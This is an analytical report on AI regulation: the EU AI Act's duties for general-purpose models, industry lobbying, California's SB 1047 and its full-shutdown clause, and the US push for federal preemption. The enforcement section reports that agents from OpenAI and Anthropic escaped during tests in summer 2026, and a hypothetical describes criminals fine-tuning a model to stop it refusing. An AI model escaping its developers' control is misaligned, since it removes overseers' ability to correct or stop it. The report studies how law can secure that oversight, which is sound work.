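The December deal rejected the three governments' plan and kept two levels of legal duty. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although developers of free open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

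Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this second group if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training passes the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold, and doubling the data would put it well above.

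A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory counted GPT-4 as the only system above the threshold.

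Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with €50 billion in sales risks a painful but survivable fine of up to €1.5 billion, while a start-up with €100 million in sales risks up to 15% of its turnover. Mistral's complaints had some basis on this point, since a small developer faces a proportionally larger maximum penalty than Google.

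| Request | Made by | Does the final Act match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Yes |
| Regulate only applications, not models | Aleph Alpha | No |
| Cover only the most capable models | Microsoft | Only for the safety duties |
| Reject the tier for the most advanced models | Google | No, though the tier is weaker than the October version |
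| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Largely: developers can run their own tests, but the Commission can appoint outside experts |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Partly: a summary of the training data is enough |
| Allow sanctions only after repeated breaches | France, Germany, Italy | No |

### How much the lobbying changed

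The documents show what the companies wanted, and official registers show that they had plenty of access. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 84 meetings with industry among the 97 on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, up to the autumn. Another 12 were with civil society and one was with academics or research institutes. But officials can meet a company and then ignore its requests, and a match between a request and the law does not prove that one caused the other.

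Perrigo found that several of OpenAI's requests had made it into Parliament's June 2023 text, which was a negotiating position and not yet law. Parliament had dropped the amendment about text and images that could pass for human work and added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk, and Voss had objected that the label would cover many harmless activities. OpenAI may have persuaded lawmakers or asked for changes that they would have made anyway.

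Judgements about who won also depend on which proposal the final law is compared with. It is much weaker than the March 2023 proposal by Parliament's lead negotiators to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, but much stricter than the Commission's 2021 draft, which placed no duties on general-purpose models as such. The success of ChatGPT probably made lawmakers more willing to regulate models, and lobbying probably persuaded them to soften their proposals.

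The evidence of influence is stronger for the European start-ups. Germany adopted Aleph Alpha's distinction between models and applications. The founder of another French start-up attended a dinner with President Macron and Mistral, then marvelled on Twitter that he could say something one week and see the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". That may overstate their influence, because the French and German governments already wanted national AI champions. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us". He may have been pleased with the concessions he had won, or the earlier warnings may have been exaggerated.

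### Signing the Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do. The Code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

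The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha as signatories. Google had earlier cast doubt on its participation. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta's top lobbyist had said earlier that year that the company would not sign without significant changes.

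Signing is weak evidence of sincerity, because it reduces paperwork and gives a company more legal certainty about duties it already has. It does add some burden, since the safety chapter commits signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators in many cases. This goes beyond the wording of the Act and revives an idea Microsoft opposed in 2023. xAI's choice is fairly consistent with Musk's stated worries, since it signed the chapter on catastrophic risk and refused the two that mostly concern other things. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret. Kaplan's objection would be reasonable if the Code did exceed the law, but Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did.

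### The campaign for delay

In June 2025 CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, urged EU leaders to pause the Act's rollout. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral's Mensch, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" covering both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. That same month, Mistral agreed to sign a code for meeting the obligations it had asked to postpone. The Commission at first refused any delay, but in November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules in its Digital Omnibus package. It had already dropped a separate directive on AI liability.

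The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl attribute the Omnibus largely to lobbying by big technology companies. The Commission adopted part of what industry had asked for, but it was also pursuing a wider programme of deregulation, so the effect of any single campaign is hard to isolate.

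Lawmakers did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025, but the rules on high-risk uses are on hold. This is the reverse of what the large developers sought in 2022, when they argued that the law should concentrate on high-risk uses. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the general-purpose duties.

### First enforcement

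On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026) pointed out in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating the models was small. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

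On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall is the closest thing in the Act to a shutdown duty. The developer would lose its European sales of that model but could keep running it elsewhere.

The first test concerns the escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents over the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission was asking for still more detail, including the number of incidents and changes to the companies' safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter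 from civil society groups, two MEPs and several researchers, who want the Commission to take stronger measures if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

The Act may not cover the escapes, because they happened during tests and lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing. In 2023 Microsoft had asked for a similar exemption for foundation models not yet on the market. If the lawyers are right, a developer could lose control of a model before release without breaking the Act's rules for the most dangerous models.

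## California's SB 1047: liability for critical harm and the full-shutdown clause

In February 2024, two months after the EU institutions agreed on the AI Act, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Wiener is a Democrat from San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. His bill would have gone further than the Act by letting the state seek damages from a developer after a catastrophe, even one that a criminal had caused with the developer's model. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. In late August the Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, both from Wiener's office. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so no court interpreted it.

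### Which models and which harms

The version that both houses passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027 these were models whose training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The compute threshold was ten times the EU's, and a model with one trillion parameters would cross it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute threshold, but it could adjust the $100 million threshold only for inflation. A model that cost less to train would therefore have stayed outside the bill, however dangerous, unless the legislature passed a new law.

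Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A company that spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model and took on the same duties.

The bill defined critical harm as any of the following, if a covered model or a derivative of one caused or "materially enabled" it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
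- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

Harm did not count as critical harm if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. If a terrorist used a recipe from a chatbot and the same recipe was in a public library, the developer would not have been liable under the bill. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

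### Reasonable care and the Attorney General

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing the planned tests and safeguards. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it in that way.

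From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked developers' compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. An incident could include a model acting on its own, if that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. California might therefore have required developers to report escapes like those of summer 2026 even if they happened during tests, which the EU Act may not cover.

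Reasonable care is the negligence standard, and the bill listed four considerations for a court to weigh:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- whether the developer had followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks

None of these was conclusive, so the bill offered no safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. A developer that faithfully followed a weak protocol could still lose in court.

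Only the Attorney General could sue developers under the bill for breaking these safety duties, though victims kept any rights they already had under tort law. A court could impose a civil penalty only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Those sums are small for a frontier developer, whose larger financial risk was from damages, which the bill did not cap, and punitive damages. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, over any violation, whether or not it had caused harm.

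### What a full shutdown covered

Opponents called the shutdown clause a kill switch. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024), written for a coalition of business groups, attacked "kill switches and full shutdown mandates". The final clause was fairly modest. It required a developer to be capable of a prompt full shutdown before training began, but it did not specify when to shut down, which each developer had to describe in its own protocol. When shutting a model down, the developer had to consider whether this might disrupt critical infrastructure, for instance because a power company relied on the model.

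A full shutdown meant stopping the training of the covered model and the operation of any copy or derivative the developer controlled. A company that sells access to a model through its own servers would have had to be able to halt the training run, the public app, the service for business customers and any customised versions it hosted. The bill did not define control, so a court might have had to decide whether a developer controlled a copy that a cloud partner ran under licence.

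The definition of full shutdown covered only copies under the developer's control, so a developer did not have to be able to stop a copy of an open-weight model that someone had downloaded or a closed model that someone had stolen. The bill addressed theft by requiring developers to secure their models, and open release by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Cloud companies had a separate shutdown duty. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using to train or run models. The operator could therefore stop a downloaded copy running on a very large rented cluster, but nobody had to be able to stop one running on the user's own hardware.

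The original clause was much harder to satisfy. California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it in February, defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies and derivatives on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without limiting "a person" to the developer. Read literally, this might have required a company that released an open-weight model to have a way to stop it on strangers' laptops, which is impossible once they have the file. The duty lapsed only if the developer could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. The final version removed this problem with the words "controlled by a developer", though opponents kept using the nickname.

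The February text also listed a full shutdown among the orders a court could make. The final version did not, but it allowed injunctions and any other relief a court thought appropriate, so a judge could probably still have ordered a full shutdown.

A company that runs its models on its own or rented servers can maintain a shutdown capability cheaply. Using it is expensive, as the first section explained, but under SB 1047 a developer would have had to use it only if its own protocol or a court required it. Accepting the final clause would therefore have been weak evidence that a leader was willing to shut down a profitable model.

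### A $600 million attack with an open-weight model

A hypothetical example illustrates the liability rules. A company spends $150 million on computing power to train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and lets anyone download it. In 2026 a criminal gang downloads the model, spends $50,000 fine-tuning it to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and has it break into the control systems of California's electricity grid. Nobody dies, but the blackout causes $600 million of damage.

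The damage exceeds $500 million, the grid is critical infrastructure, and a model carried out the attack, but it is harder to say which model counts under the bill. Under the final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a gap in the drafting seems to exclude the gang's version. But the original was still a covered model, and the Attorney General could argue that it had materially enabled the attack, since the gang had done little more than train it to comply.

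To hold the developer liable for harm, the Attorney General would have had to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to the damage. The protocol had to explain how the developer's tests dealt with later modifications, so a court would probably have asked whether the company had tried cheap fine-tuning itself. The company would have had a good defence if it had run that test, found that the altered model was little help to hackers, and taken as much care as its competitors. It would probably have lost if it had skipped the test to meet a launch date when its competitors routinely ran it.

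| Party | Position under SB 1047 | What the Attorney General would have had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | Possibly liable for damages, plus a penalty of up to $15 million for a first violation | A lack of reasonable care that led to the damage |
| The gang | Not a "developer", because it spent too little on fine-tuning | Nothing under this bill; criminal law and ordinary tort law apply |
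| A company that had instead fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for over $10 million | Developer of a new covered model | A lack of reasonable care on its own part |
| A cloud company that rented the gang a very large cluster | Had to identify its customer and be able to cut it off | A breach of those duties, with penalties of at most $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related ones |

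The bill was less clear about who would have received the damages. The introduced version mentioned damages for "persons aggrieved", but the final version authorised monetary damages without specifying whose losses they would cover. The grid's owner could also have sued the developer for ordinary negligence. The owner's main obstacle would have been persuading a court that a developer has a duty to protect strangers from downstream misuse, meaning harm that a user or another company does with the developer's model. SB 1047 would have made that argument easier by writing the duty into law.

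A developer could not have shut down a gang's copy of its open-weight model, and SB 1047 didn't require it to. Nearly all of the developer's legal exposure for such a model depended on what it did before release.

### How the bill changed

Wiener amended the bill several times. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the most important changes from August, and Pluribus News reports another, which tied civil penalties to actual harm or a threat to public safety. Some of the changes matched requests Anthropic (2024) made in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July.

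| Subject | Introduced, February 2024 | Final, August 2024 | Did Anthropic ask for the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | No; the $100 million figure was already in the bill by July |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the protocol would prevent critical harm | Reasonable care | Yes, with the protocol's quality as a factor |
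| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a new nine-member board approving its rules | Partly; it wanted the division gone and no successor |
| Lying to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil penalties only | Yes |
| Fines | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Largely |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat | For any violation | No; it wanted less enforcement before harm |
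| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Deleting a model | Named as a possible court order | Not mentioned | Partly; it proposed locking the model away instead |
| Public, uniform prices for access to models | Required | Dropped | Yes |

Amendments weakened some parts of the bill and strengthened others. The final version made audits compulsory and removed the limit on injunctions. It also removed an exemption in the February text that freed developers from most of the other duties if they could rule out dangerous capabilities.

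Lawmakers rejected several of Anthropic's requests. The company had asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, narrower protection for whistleblowers, an exemption for military and intelligence operations, and removal of the catch-all category of critical harm. It also asked lawmakers to delete the whole section on cloud companies, arguing that federal rules already required them to collect customer data. That deletion would also have removed cloud companies' shutdown duty. Anthropic did not ask for any change to developers' shutdown duty.

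### Enforcement before harm or after it

Anthropic's central request in July was to replace what it called "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. The bill then let the state sue a company for large penalties over inadequate precautions, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic proposed requiring developers to publish a protocol but letting them decide its contents. Under this proposal, the state could act before harm occurred only against a company that had no protocol, did not implement it, lied about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a protocol that fell short of best practice contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

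Anthropic's argument rested on how little anyone knew about preventing AI catastrophes. It had spent months drafting its own safety policy, with Amodei's involvement, yet first applying the policy to a product "uncovered many ambiguities". A state agency with no experience of building models might require the wrong precautions and lock them in. Developers knew their own systems best, so the threat of liability would lead them to look for precautions that worked. Anthropic also thought this approach should appeal to people who doubted the danger, because they could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril".

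The main weakness of the proposal is that a catastrophe would also harm people outside the company, and a developer can't pay more than it owns. If a precaution costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it is worth $1 billion to society. But a developer with $20 billion in assets would save only $20 million in expected damages, so the threat of liability would not justify the expense. After-the-fact liability therefore works reasonably well for a $600 million blackout but poorly for a pandemic, one of the harms that worried Anthropic most. It also depends on the people in charge taking the threat seriously. Wiener argued for compulsory rules on the grounds that nobody can tell who will be in charge of the companies a few years from now (CalMatters, 2024).

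Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophic risk would have helped only if the state noticed the danger in time, and an injunction does little once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

Enforcement before harm occurs also has a weakness, because the state can do harm by enforcing untested standards. As a compromise, the final bill would have let the Attorney General collect penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but ask a court to stop a violation at any point. For example, if a developer published a protocol with no test for biological weapons, the Attorney General could have sought a court order requiring one before release.

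### What Anthropic did with half its changes

Anthropic had promised to support the bill if lawmakers adopted all the amendments it proposed, and said it "may or may not" support it if they adopted only some. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposal. He said Anthropic now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024).

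In the letter, Amodei saw three main benefits: companies would have to adopt protocols and be honest about them, liability would give them a reason to make the protocols effective, and they would have to invest in the science of reducing risk. He considered compliance feasible. His remaining worries were that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that poorly written state rules might turn audits away from safety. He accepted that national security might in theory be a federal matter, but thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. He thought serious misuse could be one to three years away.

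The letter did not ask Newsom to sign, but Anthropic still does fairly well on the test proposed in the first section. It objected to the drafting and offered specific wording that kept a real duty in place. When lawmakers adopted about half of that wording, the company moved from withholding support to a qualified endorsement. If its drafting complaints had been an excuse, it could easily have stayed opposed, since it had reserved the right to do so.

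Anthropic's acceptance of liability is also better evidence of sincere concern than a general call for regulation, because a company that fears catastrophe should expect such a law to be expensive. But the law would have cost Anthropic less than it would have cost some competitors, because Anthropic already had a safety policy much like the required protocol, while Amodei mentions in his letter that some companies still had none. Its support is therefore weaker evidence of sincere concern than it would have been if Anthropic had had no such policy.

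### OpenAI's case for federal rules

The day Amodei wrote to Newsom, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter that federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce staff. Kwon also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and companies might leave California. He cited opposition to the bill from two prominent Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi.

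Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that Kwon's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and oversight to a state board. But he didn't mention liability, audits or the shutdown duty, and he proposed no amendments, so the letter is poor evidence of whether OpenAI would have accepted those duties in a federal law.

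A preference for federal rules was at least consistent with Altman's past position. In 2023 he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, which would have restricted developers more than anything in SB 1047, since the bill required no permission to release a model. But the three federal measures that Kwon's letter endorsed were much lighter. They backed the government's AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources, and supported AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have made a developer pay for a catastrophe or prevented a dangerous release.

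The bill also partly addressed the argument that AI regulation should be left to the federal government. It did not apply where federal law preempted it, or to products for which its rules would strictly conflict with a federal contract. If Congress had passed the clear national framework that OpenAI wanted, that framework could have replaced SB 1047. OpenAI was in effect asking California to go without such rules until Congress acted.

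Two former OpenAI employees made much the same point two days later. William Saunders, from the technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, from the policy staff, had both resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) called OpenAI's complaints "not constructive" and doubted its good faith. They wrote that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving away, and that Altman had not acted on a similar warning about Europe. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, but they contrasted it with OpenAI because it had named its concerns and changed its view after the amendments.

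Saunders and Kokotajlo also argued that OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments, and that the main difference was that the state could now enforce them. This is mostly right about testing and safety policies, but it understates the bill's other requirements, since uncapped liability and an annual outside audit are serious additions. Still, these additions should have worried OpenAI less if its commitments were sincere. As an example of a broken promise, the two men cited an early release of GPT-4 in India, which they said violated the company's internal safety procedures.

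### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", CalMatters reported. Google objected to the overall burden without identifying which duty it would refuse. It had already resisted duties on models in Brussels. Microsoft also sent a long letter, but CalMatters quotes none of its arguments.

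In June Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because there were no agreed benchmarks for the tests it required. He also complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener answered that the bill did not ban open-sourcing or cover start-ups.

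Meta's point about benchmarks was fair and close to Anthropic's, but Meta drew the opposite conclusion. Anthropic thought the lack of standards was a reason to let developers design their own tests and hold them responsible for the results. The change to reasonable care moved the bill toward Anthropic's position, because a court would have compared a developer with its peers instead of with a fixed benchmark.

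The objection about open models was stronger, and the amendments only partly answered it. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' fear that liability would discourage open-weight releases such as Meta's Llama models, which would hurt the start-ups that depend on them. The $600 million example suggests this fear was reasonable. A closed developer can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker, while an open-weight developer has to predict before release what strangers will do with the model. But if the risk of misuse was real, that was also a reason to make the developer consider it. Meta had a business interest in open release, and Zuckerberg had not signed the extinction statement, so the company's opposition to the bill is little evidence of a gap between its words and conduct.

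### Musk and the companies' employees

On 26 August Musk posted that the bill was "a tough call" but that California should "probably pass" it (Fortune, 2024). He said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years and compared AI to any other product that could endanger the public. The endorsement is better evidence of his willingness to be bound than his signature on the pause letter, which required nothing of him, because his company xAI would have had to comply for any model above the bill's thresholds. He made it two days before the Assembly voted, when the bill could still have failed. But OpenAI and Google, which were ahead of xAI, would have faced the same burdens, and Musk did not say which of the bill's duties he thought were worth having.

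About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then urged Newsom to sign. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their view that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for them. Those still working at OpenAI, Google or Meta were publicly contradicting their employer, which takes some courage. The signatories were a small share of the workforce, and many people who worry about AI choose to work on safety, so the letter does not show what most employees thought. But it weakens the claim that the tests were impractical, since some signatories had inside knowledge of the companies' systems.

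### Newsom's veto

The governor accepted more of Wiener's case than the companies had. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He dismissed the main argument in OpenAI's letter, rejecting the view that California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI, and said a state-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He also disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, such as the industry group NetChoice, whose *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) had described the bill's critical harms as "theoretical".

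Newsom gave two main reasons for the veto. First, he said the bill selected models by cost and computation, so it might create a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. Second, he said it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether people used it in a high-risk setting. He also mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation, and that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

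Trade groups had already made the objection about uses. SIIA, a software industry association, had criticised the bill for regulating AI technology instead of its high-risk applications, and Google and OpenAI had made the same argument in Europe. The argument fails here too, because a law built around high-risk settings such as hiring or medicine would not cover someone planning a biological attack with a general chatbot. The bill applied strict standards even to a model's basic functions because the same model could also help with such an attack.

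OpenAI, Meta and Google are not known to have raised Newsom's objection that the bill left out small models, and acting on it would have meant a broader law. The objection has some merit, because the bill's fixed dollar threshold would have permanently excluded cheap models. But a gap in coverage is a better reason to extend a bill than to veto it, and in 2024 the largest models were the most likely to have new and dangerous abilities.

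Newsom's veto message did not mention the shutdown clause, the burden on open-weight models or the size of the damages. It also omitted the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that developers faced liability "regardless of culpability". That complaint was misplaced, since under a reasonable-care standard culpability was the main thing the state had to prove. The companies got the result they had asked for, mostly on grounds they had not emphasised. Newsom may have been persuaded by their warnings about the state's economy and preferred to give other reasons, but we can't tell from the message.

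Wiener said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Fortune reported. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, which Wiener used the following year in SB 53, a narrower transparency bill. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" SB 1047. But in August 2024, Amodei had told Newsom that the final version of SB 1047 required companies to adopt a safety protocol "whose details are up to them".

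## Federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly because it wanted the federal government, not California, to deal with the most dangerous models. In 2025 several companies and the Trump administration went further and sought to override state AI laws. The effect on developers depends on what Congress enacts in their place.

Federal preemption could reduce or increase AI developers' duties, depending on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. Suppose one state requires developers to report serious incidents and another requires a yearly outside audit. A developer that sells the same model nationwide has to do both. If Congress overrides the two laws without replacing them, the developer has neither duty. If Congress replaces them with a law requiring reports, audits and a safety test before release, the developer has three. Congress could also set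 minimum requirements and let states add to them.

In early 2025 hardly any state laws dealt with catastrophic risk, since Newsom had vetoed the main bill that would have done so. Federal preemption would therefore mostly have blocked laws that states had not yet passed. An executive could support preemption in good faith, for instance because complying with fifty sets of rules might take up safety staff's time. The best guide to an executive's motives is the federal duty he or she would accept in exchange.

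### What the companies told the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan, and the companies replied in March. Lehane (2025), writing as OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participating companies would share what they knew about risks and let federal experts test their models. In return, they would receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations" on the security of frontier models. His example of such a regulation was SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed five months earlier. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes him as saying that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

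OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047 left open whether the company would accept similar duties in a federal law. The White House's request gave OpenAI a good opportunity to propose some, but the company instead asked for relief from state duties in return for voluntary cooperation. The new administration disliked regulation, so OpenAI may have thought that asking for binding rules was pointless. Lehane also argued that state laws would help China, because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. That is a reason to want one national law, which could still be binding.

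Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Google wanted a national framework focused on security, but the only tests it proposed were voluntary. It wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development, and that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Under that rule, the developer in the earlier $600 million blackout example would owe nothing, even if it had skipped a test that all its competitors ran. Google reasoned that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it. But developers control how well a model resists misuse, so the same principle supports some liability for them too.

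Google also complained that AI policy had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Hassabis had signed the extinction statement less than two years earlier, but, as with Google's lobbying in Brussels, the company's policy staff may not have been expressing his view.

Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open-weight models. Meta also warned that fragmented state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

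Anthropic (2025) did not ask for preemption. It wrote that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required" to test their systems for those risks. The duty would begin only once the government could judge that evidence, so it had no set date. Neither OpenAI nor Google proposed a compulsory duty for itself.

Platformer counted one use of the word "safety" in each of OpenAI's and Google's submissions and none in Meta's. Even Anthropic used it only in the name of the AI Safety Institute. The count is weak evidence of what the companies believed, because Vice President J.D. Vance had just told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Anthropic framed its case in terms of national security instead.

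### Altman on approval before release

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the United States to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system of government approval for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous" and asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch". In 2023 he had asked the Senate for licensing, which would have been a form of government approval.

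The two positions are compatible in principle, as was the case with his criticism of the EU's draft, and Cruz's wording encouraged him to answer no. The competition had also become closer. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI rated R1's reasoning as at best on par with that of several American models, and Lehane warned in his submission that the American lead was narrowing.

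But models had become much more capable since 2023, which should have strengthened the case for licensing if Altman had asked for it because of the danger. Senators of both parties were eager for regulation in 2023, but by 2025 the party in power regarded it as a threat to American leadership. Altman's position suited his audience both times. His 2023 request therefore looks more like support for an idea that was unlikely to become law than willingness to operate under a licence.

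### The ten-year moratorium

Days after the hearing, House Republicans added a freeze on state AI regulation to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May. The freeze would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The main exceptions were for laws that made AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treated AI like any other technology. An ordinary negligence suit would probably have survived under the second exception, but a statute written specifically for AI, such as SB 1047, would not have.

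The bill created no federal safety duties to replace the state ones. Senate rules kept provisions unrelated to the budget out of this kind of bill, so Cruz rewrote the freeze as a condition on federal broadband money.

Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium in the *New York Times* on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology changing so quickly. He warned that without a federal plan it would produce "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes his alternative, a federal law requiring developers of the most capable models to publish how they test them, reduce risks and decide on release. States could pass narrow disclosure rules in the meantime, which the federal standard could later override.

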